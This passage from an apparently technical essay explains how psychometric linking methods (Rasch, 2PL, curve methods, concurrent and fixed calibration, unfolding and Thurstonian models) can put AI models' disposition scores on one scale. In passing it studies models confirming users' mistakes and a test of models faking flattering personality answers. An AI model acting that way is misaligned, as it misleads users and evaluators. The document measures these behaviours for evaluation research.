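In the 2PL, by contrast, the panel's spread sets the unit, so k multiplies panel Y's discriminations and doesn't change the locations. Mean/sigma doesn't use the discriminations, so it still gives the correct ratio of spreads, but mean/mean gives k times that ratio. If team Y had run its models at half of team X's temperature, so that k = 2, and the locations were those in the example, mean/mean would give *A* = 2.5 and *B* = 0.75. It would move the model at 0.6 to 2.25, which is one point too far. No straight line can make the curves match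 in this case, so Haebara and Stocking–Lord trade off matching the locations against matching the slopes.

An evaluator should therefore calculate *A* by both mean/mean and mean/sigma, even if she prefers a curve method for the final conversion. If the two values differ by more than chance would explain, a difference in consistency is one likely cause, and the mean/mean value divided by the mean/sigma value estimates k. Teams can remove the part of that difference caused by temperature by agreeing on one setting, but not the part that comes from some models being more predictable than others. The converted θ values leave k out, so teams should report it separately.

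### How precise are *A* and *B*?

*A* and *B* come from estimated locations and discriminations, so they inherit the errors in those estimates. Statisticians usually calculate the effect with the delta method. They work out how much *A* and *B* would change if each anchor estimate changed slightly, and combine these sensitivities with the variances and covariances of the estimates:

Cov(*A*, *B*) ≈ D V D′

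V holds the variances and covariances of the anchor estimates, D holds the sensitivities, and D′ is D with its rows and columns exchanged.

Ogasawara (2000), in *Asymptotic Standard Errors of IRT Equating Coefficients Using Moments*, derived the sensitivities for the moment methods and tested the result in 100 simulations. Each used ten anchors and two groups of 1,000 people, with true values of *A* = 1.2 and *B* = 0.5. The table gives the standard deviation of each coefficient across the simulations, followed by the resulting error in a typical converted θ.

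| Method | *A* | *B* | Converted θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean/sigma | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.154 |
| Mean/mean | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.101 |
| Mean/geometric mean | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.097 |

On average, the formulas gave standard errors within 0.004 of these values. They underestimated the variation in *B* when the software approximated the bell curve of abilities with only five points.

Mean/sigma's estimate of *A* varies twice as much as mean/mean's, even though, as Briggs remarks, locations are typically easier to estimate than discriminations. Mean/sigma uses the standard deviation of the locations, which depends heavily on the most extreme items, and those have the least certain locations.

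The error in a converted θ also depends on the model's position:

Var(*A*θ + *B*) = θ² Var(*A*) + 2θ Cov(*A*, *B*) + Var(*B*)

At θ = 0 only the error in *B* matters. Far from zero the first term dominates, so a poor estimate of *A* most affects comparisons of very cautious or very deferential models. All the models converted from Y share the same errors in *A* and *B*, so these errors can't reverse the order of two Y models, but they can move a Y model past an X model. The lead of 0.35 in the four-anchor example is a little over twice Ogasawara's 0.154. That comparison doesn't allow for errors in the two models' own θ values, and Ogasawara had ten anchors rather than four.

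Haebara and Stocking–Lord have no direct formula for *A* and *B*, but the delta method still works. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in both directions. When an anchor estimate changes slightly, the minimum has to move just far enough to keep both slopes at zero. This condition gives the sensitivities:

D = −H⁻¹G

H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to *A* and *B*, and G contains the mixed derivatives with respect to *A* or *B* and each anchor estimate.

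Ogasawara published standard errors of this kind for two-option items in 2001. Andersson (2018), in *Asymptotic Variance of Linking Coefficient Estimators for Polytomous IRT Models*, extended them to items with more than two ordered answers, such as refusing, complying in part and complying fully. His formulas were accurate in the conditions he simulated. In those simulations, the Haebara and Stocking–Lord methods did better than several moment methods and nearly as well as concurrent calibration, which fits all the answers together. For unordered options, *Asymptotic Standard Errors of Parameter Scale Transformation Coefficients in Test Equating* found that the delta method gave accurate standard errors for a curve method.

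There is less evidence for choosing between the two curve methods. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Lee and Ban in which Haebara had the lower error, but the groups in that comparison were random samples from one population. Either method is a reasonable default for a pair of forms.

Ogasawara's standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of respondents, so with 40 AI models instead of 1,000 people they would be about five times as large, or roughly 0.3 for mean/mean's *A* and 0.4 for its *B*. This calculation assumes one answer per item and applies a large-sample formula to a much smaller sample than it was meant for. Repeated trials should reduce the errors, but treating 100 repeats from one model as 100 separate respondents will make the standard errors far too small.

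*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* gives a way to calculate the V in the formula for data from language models. It divides the data into clusters, estimates how much each cluster shifts the estimates, and calculates the variances and covariances from those shifts. If each cluster held all the answers from one model or one family of models, repeated answers would no longer count as independent evidence. The paper describes its standard errors as approximations, which may matter when there are few clusters.

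### Chains of links

Evaluators who revise a benchmark every few months will sooner or later want to compare two models whose forms have no anchors in common. They can go through the versions in between. If the first link has coefficients *A*₁ and *B*₁ and the second has *A*₂ and *B*₂, the whole conversion is

θ_final = *A*₂(*A*₁θ + *B*₁) + *B*₂ = *A*₁*A*₂θ + (*A*₂*B*₁ + *B*₂)

Each link adds its own error, and later values of *A* multiply the errors in earlier values of *B*. If the links have independent errors of similar size and *A* is near 1, the standard error grows roughly with the square root of the number of links.

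Battauz (2011), in *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating*, measured this growth with four simulated forms of 30 items each. Every pair of forms shared five items, except forms 1 and 4. She converted form 1 to form 2 directly, then through form 3, and then through forms 3 and 4. The standard deviation of *A* rose from 0.079 to 0.117 and then 0.138, close to the 0.112 and 0.137 that the square-root rule predicts. The standard deviation of *B* rose from 0.071 to 0.122 and then 0.142.

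Longer routes can still add useful evidence. Battauz averaged the three routes with weights chosen to minimise the variance of the converted scores, and the standard deviations of *A* and *B* fell to 0.067 and 0.066, lower than with the direct link alone. With an unweighted average, *B* varied slightly more than with the direct link.

Her example with real data shows how imprecise a chained conversion can be. Five groups of 202 to 513 Italian students took five mathematics forms of 11 items each. Forms 1 and 2 shared no items, so she linked them through form 4 and again through form 5. The first route gave *B* = 0.59 and the second gave 1.03. Their standard errors were 0.34 and 0.42, which few evaluators would accept when ranking AI models.

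### Linking many forms at once

When one scale can be converted into another by several routes, the results will generally differ. Suppose three teams have scales X, Y and Z with the same unit, and each pair of forms shares the same number of anchors. The anchors shared by X and Y put Y's zero at 0.5 on X, and those shared by Y and Z put Z's zero at 0.2 on Y, so Z's zero should be at 0.7 on X. But the anchors shared by X and Z put it at 0.9.

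When a team adds forms to a calibrated pool one at a time, the order determines how the conflict is resolved. If Y enters first, it stays at 0.5 and Z gets 0.8, the average of 0.7 and 0.9. If Z enters first, it stays at 0.9 and Y gets 0.6. Battauz proved that the usual procedure inherently depends on order. The procedure also never revises an earlier form when later ones add evidence. Battauz recommends using the pool to choose items for new forms but calculating the conversions separately.

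Haberman (2009), in *Linking Parameter Estimates Derived From an Item Response Model Through Separate Calibrations*, introduced a regression that links a very large number of forms together. Each team still calibrates its form separately. Let a_jt and b_jt be the estimates for item j on form t, and let a_j and b_j be the item's unknown values on the common scale. One form serves as the base, with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0. The procedure first chooses the *A*_t and a_j that minimise

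Σ_t Σ_j (log a_jt − log *A*_t − log a_j)²

It then holds the *A*_t fixed and chooses the *B*_t and b_j that minimise

Σ_t Σ_j (*A*_t b_jt + *B*_t − b_j)²

Each sum includes only the items in form t. With two forms, the method reduces to mean/geometric mean. In the three-team example, where each anchor appears in exactly two forms, it spreads the disagreement of 0.2 equally over the three links. This puts Y's zero at 0.57 and Z's at 0.83, regardless of which form came first. The R function documented in *Linking in the 2PL/Generalized Partial Credit Model* does this calculation from the teams' lists of item estimates.

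Simultaneous linking avoids the choice of route, but it shares the main weakness of the moment methods, which is that it finds *A* from the discriminations alone before using the locations. Liu and colleagues tested whether the advantage outweighs this weakness. They simulated 15 yearly forms of 50 items, with 1,500 people taking each form. In one design, only neighbouring years shared items, so Stocking–Lord needed 14 successive links to bring the last year onto the first year's scale, while Haberman's procedure needed a single run. In the other design, each of seven ten-item blocks appeared in five different years.

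Overall the differences were trivial, though Haberman's procedure recovered the discriminations better and Stocking–Lord recovered the locations better. An earlier study by Lu and Antal, which Liu and colleagues summarise, was more favourable to simultaneous linking. It found an advantage when items appeared in more than three forms, preferably more than five, and when their properties drifted unsystematically over time. An AI evaluator can easily reuse items this way by keeping a few private anchors in every version of a benchmark, which also directly links its oldest and newest models.

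## What changes when all answers are fitted together or the anchors are held fixed?

The methods so far start with a separate calibration of each form and then convert between them. An evaluator who has every model's answers can skip the conversion. In concurrent calibration, she fits all the forms in one run, so the estimates are on one scale. In fixed-parameter calibration, she holds the anchors at their values from an earlier run and estimates everything else.

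### One matrix with gaps

Concurrent calibration needs one table with a row for every model and a column for every distinct item. Two 60-item forms that share 20 anchors make 100 columns, and each model has answers in 60 of them and gaps in the other 40. Each anchor has one column, so the program estimates one location and one discrimination for it from both panels' answers. If panel Y gives more deferential answers to the anchors, the program places Y's models higher on the scale, because it can't move the anchors for Y alone.

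The program also estimates a separate distribution of θ for each panel, because a single curve for everyone would give the biased locations that Eggen and Verhelst found. It usually represents each distribution as shares on a grid of points θ_k. Write π_gk for the share of panel g at point k, and f_ij(θ_k) for the probability that a model at that point would answer item j as model i did. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded answers, is

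L = Π_g Π_i Σ_k π_gk Π_j f_ij(θ_k)

where i covers the models in panel g and j covers only the items that model i answered.

*Multiple Group IRT Fixed-Parameter Estimation for Maintaining an Established Ability Scale* (Kim and Kolen, 2016) describes the usual way to maximise this, the EM algorithm. The program starts from rough guesses and uses each model's answers to calculate how probable it is that the model belongs at each grid point. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of models at each point and, for each item, the expected number of scored choices there. The program then refits the item curves and the shares to those numbers, and repeats the cycle until the estimates barely change. To fix the scale, it holds one panel's average at 0 and its standard deviation at 1.

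A missing answer adds no factor to the likelihood. As Briggs notes, this treats the answer as missing at random, which means that whether it is missing may depend on the panel or on the recorded answers, but not on what the model would have answered. The assumption is safe when a team never ran the item. It probably fails when the team ran the item but left a blank because the model refused or gave an unreadable reply, since a refusal may itself reflect the disposition. The scoring rule should therefore cover every possible reply.

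Adaptive testing can satisfy this assumption, as Eggen and Verhelst showed, but it can still calibrate items poorly. *Effect of Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2014) points out that adaptive tests match items to the test-taker's level, so each item gets sparse answers from a narrow range of people. This harms estimates of discrimination most. A model at an item's location makes the scored choice half the time whatever the item's discrimination, so its answers don't help estimate the discrimination. For an item with a discrimination of 1, an answer from a model half a logit away carries about a seventh as much information about the discrimination as an answer from a model two logits away. An evaluator who chooses items adaptively should therefore also give new items to models well above and below the items' expected locations.

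### Freezing the anchors

Fixed-parameter calibration uses the same likelihood but holds the anchors' locations and discriminations constant. In Kim and Kolen's version, the first cycle estimates where the new respondents are on the scale from their answers to the anchors alone, then uses that estimate to fit the new items. Later cycles use the answers to both the anchors and the new items. The program must not reset any panel to an average of 0, because the anchors already define the scale's zero and unit.

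The program must, however, estimate the new panel's distribution. Suppose the new models' true mean is 1 but the program fixes it at 0. It will then tend to account for their deferential answers by estimating the new items as more tempting than they are, with locations up to a logit too low.

Once the new items have their values, placing another model requires estimating only its θ. Wang and colleagues score new models this way, using anchors they calibrated together on their fixed panel.

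### When a new model arrives

With concurrent calibration, adding a model means refitting all the answers, and earlier models' scores can change even though their behaviour hasn't. Suppose 40 models have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a very deferential model joins them at 4. If the program standardises all 41 together, the average rises to about 0.10 and the standard deviation to about 1.16. A model that scored 1 now scores 0.77. The evaluator can prevent this by defining the scale on the original 40 and treating new models as a separate group.

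When all answers are fitted together, a new model's answers change the item estimates. If they raise the locations of all the items on model B's form by 0.1 logits, B's estimate also rises by 0.1 under the Rasch formula, and B can overtake a model that answered different items. The change may be an improvement, because the new estimates rest on more evidence, but it is awkward for anyone who has already cited the old ranking.

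Holding the anchors fixed leaves every published score unchanged, but it also preserves the errors in the old calibration. If one of three equally informative anchors is 0.3 logits too high, every new model scored on those three will be about 0.1 too high, and testing more models won't correct it. The error largely cancels when comparing two new models that answered the same anchors, but not when comparing a new model with an old one placed using other items. The usual standard errors are also too small, because they treat the fixed anchor values as exact.

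Kim and Kolen suggest checking the anchors before holding them fixed. The evaluator calibrates the new form separately, plots the anchors' new estimates against the old ones, and drops any anchor that lies far from the straight line. Kim and Kolen expect a few bad anchors to do limited harm, since the answers to the new items also help locate the respondents on the scale.

For a public ranking of models, I would expect neither method alone to be enough.

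The team can estimate the item parameters from all of the first panel's answers together, hold them fixed while it scores new models, and re-estimate them on announced dates, publishing the old and new scores side by side.

### Hanson and Béguin's simulation

Hanson and Béguin (1999) ran the best-known test of concurrent against separate calibration, in *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters*. They took realistic item values from two 60-item mathematics forms of the ACT, an American college admissions test, and rearranged the items so that the two simulated forms had 20 in common. They modelled responses with the 2PL plus an extra parameter for lucky guesses.

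They varied four things:

- the number of respondents per form (1,000 or 3,000)
- the number of common items (10 or 20)
- the groups' averages (equal or one standard deviation apart)
- the program (BILOG-MG or MULTILOG)

In each case they compared concurrent calibration with separate calibration followed by mean/mean, mean/sigma, Haebara or Stocking–Lord. That made 80 conditions, with 50 simulated data sets for each. They measured the error in converting scores from one form to the other and the gap between the estimated and true item curves, both as mean squared errors, which combine systematic bias with random variation.

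More respondents, more common items and equal groups reduced the error. The two curve methods, Haebara and Stocking–Lord, did much better than the two moment methods, especially on score conversion, and neither curve method consistently beat the other. These differences were much larger than the difference between concurrent calibration and the curve methods.

With BILOG-MG, concurrent calibration had lower error than the curve methods in 31 of 32 comparisons. Its advantage was larger when the groups differed, mainly because it had less bias. With MULTILOG, it also did better when the groups were equal. When they differed, it was still better on the item curves, but Stocking–Lord was better on score conversion. Most of those concurrent MULTILOG runs had not quite converged after 100 cycles, so this exception may be due to the software rather than to concurrent calibration itself.

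Part of concurrent calibration's advantage also comes from how Hanson and Béguin scored the separate method. Concurrent calibration estimates each common item from both groups' answers, but they took the separate method's estimates for those items from the first form only. They acknowledge that also using the second form's answers could reduce the error. Consistent with this, the gap between the methods was larger for common items than for the rest.

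Hanson and Béguin concluded that the evidence did not justify abandoning separate calibration. Hanson had seen several cases in which comparing two sets of estimates for the same anchors exposed serious problems that a single set would have hidden. Other studies disagree about which method is more accurate. In a 1998 study that Hanson and Béguin discuss, Kim and Cohen found separate calibration more accurate when there were few common items, but they used a different program for each method. In *A comparison of equating/linking using the Stocking-Lord method and concurrent calibration*, Tian (2011) simulated forms with 5, 10 or 15 common items and generally found concurrent calibration more accurate.

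All these respondents followed the response model that the researchers then fitted, but real AI models don't. In *Effect of Noncompensatory Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent estimation*, Béguin and Hanson (2001) relaxed this assumption by simulating people with two traits, where strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. When only one trait was fitted, concurrent calibration still had lower or similar error compared with separate calibration in most cases. Fitting both traits generally worked better than either single-trait method. They also cite their earlier work on traits that can compensate for each other, in which both single-trait methods sometimes had very large errors when the groups differed. Fitting all the answers together won't fix a form that mixes deference with a habit of saying "yes".

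### The Iowa comparisons

Two reports from a measurement centre at the University of Iowa add fixed parameters to the comparison. Lee and Ban (2007), in *Comparison of Three IRT Linking Procedures in the Random Groups Equating Design*, simulated a design in which one group takes an old form, and later a second group takes the same form while a third takes a new one. The analysis assumes that forms were randomly assigned at the later sitting, so that the second and third groups are equivalent.

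Their fixed method differs from Kim and Kolen's. They score the second group twice, first with the old item values and then with freshly estimated ones, and use the two sets of θ values to find the conversion. The table gives the mean squared error of the new form's item curves, multiplied by 1,000, with 75 items and 3,000 people per group. The last column gives the error without any linking, as a baseline for judging the size of the others.

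| True averages of the three groups | Concurrent | Stocking–Lord | Fixed | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.261 |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.261 |
| 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.184 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.261 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.077 |

The later groups are really equivalent only in the first row. A difference of 0.2 between them can nearly quadruple the error, a much larger effect than the choice of method has. Two random groups of 20 AI models would typically differ by more than 0.2.

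Kim and Kolen tested a design closer to a growing benchmark. A first new form had ten old items with established values and shared ten of its 30 new items with a second new form, which had no old items. The two groups had different averages and spreads. Kim and Kolen compared a single run with the old items fixed, a concurrent run followed by a Stocking–Lord conversion, and two separate runs with a chain of conversions. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) over 100 simulations with 500 people per group:

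| Quantity | Fixed | Concurrent, then linked | Separate, then linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group's average | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Second group's standard deviation | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| Locations of the second form's 30 unshared items | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.237 |

The fixed method did best because it had no conversion to add error, even though the fixed values were estimates from 1,000 simulated people. With 2,000 people per group, the errors in the last row were almost equal, at 0.161, 0.163 and 0.165. The simulation favoured fixed anchors because their true values never changed. Kim and Kolen say that little is known about how the method performs when those values do change or when the response model does not fit.

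### From thousands of people to a few dozen models

The smallest groups in these comparisons had 500 people. An evaluator estimating an item's Rasch location from one answer per model would get a standard error of about 0.07 logits with 1,000 models and about 0.35 with 40. These figures assume that the evaluator already knows the models' θ values, and that those values centre on the item's location with a standard deviation of 1.

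Repeated trials reduce this error, but only up to a point. Each model may have its own quirk on the item, and a quirk of 0.8 logits would turn a rate of 50% into 69%. If the quirks have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, the standard error for 40 models is about 0.37 with one trial each, 0.17 with ten and 0.13 with a hundred, after which more trials hardly help. The simulations had no such quirks, so their rankings of the methods may not hold where quirks cause most of the error.

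Repeated trials can also make the software's grid of θ values too coarse. Kim and Kolen used 51 points from −5 to 5, spaced 0.2 apart. That is fine for people, but 100 trials on each of 60 items would give a model's θ a nominal standard error of about 0.03, so the program would in effect round each model to the nearest grid point. The evaluator needs to either use a much finer grid or estimate each θ directly. Psychometricians often avoid direct estimation for people because a few answers per person leave errors in θ that distort the item estimates. That problem should be small with a hundred trials per item.

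Priors, the assumptions about plausible values that the program combines with the data, matter more in small panels. Kim and Kolen's prior for the discriminations had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If 1,000 models each gave one answer to an item in the middle of the panel with a discrimination of about 1, this prior would pull the estimate less than 3% of the way from the value given by the data alone to the prior's centre. With 40 models, the pull would be about 40% of the way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination between safety items, and such a prior would hide much of this variation.

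The evaluator must also choose how to estimate θ. Maximum likelihood takes the value that makes the model's answers most probable, but this value is infinite if the model makes the scored choice every time. The expected a posteriori (EAP) method averages the possible values, weighting each by its probability given the answers and the prior. This always gives a finite estimate but pulls it towards the prior's average. With 25 items, 3,000 people per group and equivalent later groups, Lee and Ban's fixed method had a mean squared error (again multiplied by 1,000) of 0.006 with maximum likelihood and 0.014 with EAP. EAP's pull towards 0 made the second group look less able than it was, so the conversion corrected too little.

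When an AI model answers ten Rasch items once each, EAP with a standard normal prior typically moves its estimate about a third of the way to the average, so an unusually cautious model would look much more ordinary than it is. With 100 trials per item, the estimate moves about half a percent of the way.

A small panel also favours a simpler response model. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, from Cambridge Assessment, recommends a Rasch-type model, ideally with concurrent estimation, as a good default for exams. That seems sensible for 40 AI models with one answer per item. Safety items do differ in discrimination, but those differences can't be estimated well from so few answers. The 2PL becomes practical with many trials per item and models spread along the scale.

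| Situation | Preferable method |
|---|---|
| New scale, with all the answers available | Concurrent calibration |
| Published scores must not move when new models arrive | Fixed-parameter calibration |
| Only the old item estimates are available | Fixed-parameter calibration, or separate calibration with a curve method |
| Doubts about the anchors or about what the forms measure | Separate calibration first, to compare the anchor estimates |
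| A few dozen models with one answer per item | Concurrent calibration with the Rasch formula |

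## Which response model suits choices that have no right answer?

The Rasch formula and the 2PL come from ability testing, where a stronger student is more likely to get any question right. Psychometricians call them dominance models because a higher level of the trait always makes the scored choice more likely.

That suits the Sydney item, since a more deferential model is presumably more likely to confirm the mistake, but it suits other items badly. For example, a user might ask how many paracetamol tablets she can take in a day, and the AI model can answer plainly, answer with a warning about overdose, or decline. If the disposition is caution and the scored choice is the answer with a warning, that choice is most likely at a level of caution somewhere in between, because an incautious model leaves the warning out and a very cautious one declines. Ideal-point models describe this pattern,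 with a choice being most likely when the respondent's level matches the item's and less likely as the respondent's level moves away in either direction.

An evaluator can often avoid the problem by recording which of the three options the AI model chose. The options run from least to most cautious, and the probability that the AI model chooses a given option or a more cautious one rises steadily with its caution. A graded response model, a dominance model for ordered answers, uses those probabilities.

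The problem remains when the record doesn't show which side a model fell on. For example, a model may reject the statement "Assistants should add warnings to medical answers" either because it finds warnings pointless or because it thinks assistants shouldn't give medical answers at all. The bilogistic formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, which also rises and then falls, is one response to this, and psychometricians have an older one.

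### The unfolding model

The generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM) is the most widely used ideal-point model. Number the answers to an item from 0 (strongest disagreement) to C (strongest agreement). *Estimating the Multidimensional Generalized Graded Unfolding Model with Covariates* gives the probability of answer z in a form equivalent to this:

P(z) = N_z / (N_0 + N_1 + … + N_C)

N_z = exp(α[z(θ − δ) − T_z]) + exp(α[(M − z)(θ − δ) − T_z])

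Here α is the item's discrimination and M is 2C + 1. T_z is the sum of the item's thresholds τ up to answer z, with the threshold for answer 0 set to zero. The location δ marks the level at which agreement is most likely, unlike b in the earlier formulas, which marks the level at which agreement reaches one half.

Each N has two terms because a respondent can give the same answer from either side. A yes-or-no item has four hidden answers: "no" from below, "yes" from below, "yes" from above and "no" from above. The evaluator observes only "yes" or "no", so the formula adds the two "yes" terms together and the two "no" terms together.

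With α = 1 and a threshold of −2, a model at the item's location agrees 88% of the time. The rate falls equally in both directions, to 78% one unit away, 53% two units away and 28% three units away.

Suppose an old panel's models are at −3, −2 and −1 on the scale and the item is at 0. Their rates of 28%, 53% and 78% look like an ordinary rising curve. Newer, more cautious models at 1, 2 and 3 would have rates of 78%, 53% and 28%. An evaluator who assumes the curve keeps rising will place the most cautious new model at the same point as the least cautious old one. The result would look like anchor drift, even though the item hasn't changed.

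A second anchor at a different location resolves the ambiguity. A model that agrees with the first item 78% of the time is at either −1 or 1. On a similar item located at 2, it will agree 28% of the time if it is at −1 and 78% of the time if it is at 1.

The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, because the probabilities stay the same if every θ and δ changes sign. Three anchors at −1, 0 and 2 on one team's scale may be at 1, 0 and −2 on another's. Mean/sigma would not correct this, since a ratio of standard deviations is never negative. A plot of one set of locations against the other would show the reversal, and the teams can prevent it by agreeing beforehand which of two items has the higher location. Once the directions match, the conversion works as before, except that it also multiplies the thresholds by *A*.

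In *Evaluating Anchor-Item Designs for Concurrent Calibration With the GGUM*, Joo, Lee and Stark (2017) examined whether anchors work as well in the GGUM as in dominance models, which few researchers had checked. They wrote software that fits all the forms together using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that draws many plausible sets of parameter values instead of searching for a single best one. They then simulated three ways of distributing the anchors among forms, both for groups at similar levels and for groups at different levels.

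A block-interlaced design recovered the parameters best in nearly all conditions. Interlaced designs generally use different blocks of items to link different forms, whereas the simplest anchor design repeats one block in every form. The result seems plausible, because an ideal-point curve is easiest to estimate when respondents fall on both sides of its peak, and interlacing gives more anchor items a chance of meeting that condition. But the simulated respondents followed the GGUM exactly, which real AI models won't do.

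### Preferences and noise

Many disposition items ask a model to choose between options, such as a safe plan and a risky one. Random utility models treat the choice as a comparison. Each option has a utility, meaning how strongly it attracts the chooser, and some random noise. The chooser takes the option with the higher total. If the noise has a suitable bell-like shape (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing x over y is

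P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_x − u_y)/s))

where u is utility and s is the size of the noise. With s = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, the subject of a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The Rasch formula is a special case. On the Sydney item, the utility of confirming minus the utility of correcting is θ − b.

Adding the same number to both utilities leaves the choice probability unchanged, so choices reveal only differences in utility. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number also leaves the probability unchanged. Utility is therefore measured in units of the noise in the chooser's decisions, and a "strong" preference is a difference in utility that is large compared with that noise.

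Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, fitted a close relative of this model to GPT-5.1. He wrote 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave and had GPT-5.1 choose between every two of them ten times, making 102,960 choices. Its choices were circular (x beat y, y beat z and z beat x) in only 0.22% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Fang and colleagues note that no set of utilities can reproduce circular preferences. The fitted utilities also predicted the more frequent choice with 92.79% accuracy. Both figures depend only on which option wins, so they don't test whether the fitted model gets the strength of the preferences right.

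Fitting another AI model in the same way would not put the two on one scale, even if both were fitted to the same 144 descriptions. Each model would have its own list of utilities, and the two might not value any description equally. Forcing the lists to have the same average and spread would rule out some of the differences an evaluator wants to measure. Anchor-item equating requires a response model in which the options have fixed properties and only the chooser's disposition varies.

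### When does a common slope correct for noise?

A single choice shows which option a model prefers but not how strongly, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a slight preference for the better outcome may not justify a small chance of disaster. Repeating the choice shows how often the model picks each option, but that rate depends on noise as well as on the strength of the preference, so a model sampled more deterministically will seem to have stronger preferences. If the model always gives the same answer, its choices show only how it ranks the options.

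When every model in a panel has the same noise, mean/sigma gives the right positions on both Rasch and 2PL scales.

That correction fails when the noise differs between models within a panel. Suppose three anchors have known locations of −1, 0 and 1. Model C switches from one choice to the other at θ = 1, but its log-odds are twice what the Rasch formula predicts, so it makes the scored choice on 98%, 88% and 50% of trials. Model D switches at 1.2 and has the noise the Rasch formula assumes, so its rates are 90%, 77% and 55%. The Rasch formula places C at 1.5 and D at 1.2, which reverses their order even though both models answered the same form.

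With enough trials, an evaluator can estimate a separate slope for each model. C's log-odds on the three anchors are 4, 2 and 0. They fall by 2 for each unit of location, so C's consistency is 2, and they reach zero at a location of 1, which is C's true switching point. With 100 trials per anchor, the standard error of that slope is about 0.3. The slope can't be estimated if all three anchors are at the same location.

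A slope of any kind also fails if the noise doesn't shrink all log-odds by the same factor. If a model picks an option at random in a tenth of trials, perhaps because it misreads the format, log-odds of 4 shrink to about 2.6, a loss of a third, while log-odds of 1 shrink to 0.89, a loss of a ninth, so no single multiplier restores both. A model that reasons at length before choosing may cause a similar problem, because temperature affects every step of the reasoning and its effect on the final choice can differ between items.

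Whether to correct for noise depends on what you want to know. A user who wants to know how often a model will confirm her mistakes needs the raw log-odds at the temperature she will use. A researcher who wants to know at what point a model switches from correcting mistakes to confirming them should remove the noise first.

### Choosing between statements

Questionnaires often have respondents rate statements one at a time, which lets a model agree with every flattering statement. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent sees blocks of two or more statements, usually about different traits, and chooses the statement in each block that describes it best.

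Counting how often the respondent chose each trait, the obvious way to score such a test, can't show differences in overall level. Suppose one model has levels of 3, 2 and 1 on caution, curiosity and warmth, and another has 1, 0 and −1. Both prefer caution statements to curiosity statements, and curiosity statements to warmth statements, so they get the same counts even though the first model is two units higher on every trait. Such scores, called ipsative, add up to the same total for every respondent, which makes comparisons between individuals impossible (Schulte et al., 2020). Anchors can't help, because the counts contain no overall level to link.

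Thurstonian item response theory tries to recover the levels. It is named after Louis Thurstone, who described choices as comparisons of noisy utilities in 1927. The utility of statement j is μ_j + β_jθ_a plus normally distributed noise with variance ψ_j². Here μ_j is the statement's average appeal, θ_a is the respondent's level on the trait that the statement measures, and β_j is how strongly that trait affects the utility. Bunji and Okada (2024) give the resulting probability of choosing j over a statement k about trait b, here with θ for the traits:

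P(j over k) = Φ((μ_j − μ_k + β_jθ_a − β_kθ_b) / √(ψ_j² + ψ_k²))

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability.

Suppose the two statements are "I check facts before answering" and "I enjoy new ideas", with equal appeal, β = 1 for both and a denominator of 1. A model with a caution of 1 and a curiosity of 0 chooses the first statement 84% of the time. So does a model with a caution of 2 and a curiosity of 1, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two levels.

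If the second statement is instead "New ideas bore me", for which β is −1, the numerator becomes the sum of the two levels, and the rates are 84% for the first model and 99.9% for the second. Pairs that combine a positive statement with a reversed one therefore provide most of the information about overall level. Unequal values of β also provide some, but less if the values are close.

Many commercial test developers have adapted their questionnaires to this method, according to Schulte et al., but there are alternatives. In *Multidimensional generalized partial preference model for forced choice items*, Furr and Fu propose a dominance model built on whole ranking patterns. It adds to two existing approaches, the pairwise approach and one in which the respondent selects statements in sequence.

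Forced choices can also follow an ideal-point model, in which the respondent chooses the statement nearer its own level. *Linking Methods for the Zinnes–Griggs Pairwise Preference IRT Model* (Lee, Joo and Stark, 2016) compares four linking methods for one such model. Tu, Kumar and colleagues extended mean/mean, mean/sigma and the two curve methods to forced choices involving several traits.

### A desirability-matched test of language models

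In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used a Thurstonian model to study how far language models choose answers that make a good impression. They took 98 statements measuring the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

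An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching the statements in each pair as closely as possible in desirability. For example, it paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure". The largest gap in desirability within a pair was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03.

Okada and colleagues tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented personas with known trait levels. It responded to the 30 pairs and also rated the same 60 statements singly, using seven-point scales in both formats. In each format, it answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. For each format, they fitted a single response model to the answers from all nine models under both instructions. In effect, they used concurrent calibration with every item as an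 anchor.

Okada and colleagues measured faking as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. Nine models and five traits give 45 measurements per format. All 45 showed a significant shift in the desirable direction with single ratings, but only 4 shifts were significant with matched pairs. Given 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift had to reach roughly half its standard deviation to be significant, so the other 41 may include some moderate shifts. They report that some models still gave distorted answers in the paired format.

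The paired format recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less well than ratings did, although most correlations between intended and estimated levels were still 0.5 or higher. The shorter test may explain part of this difference, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

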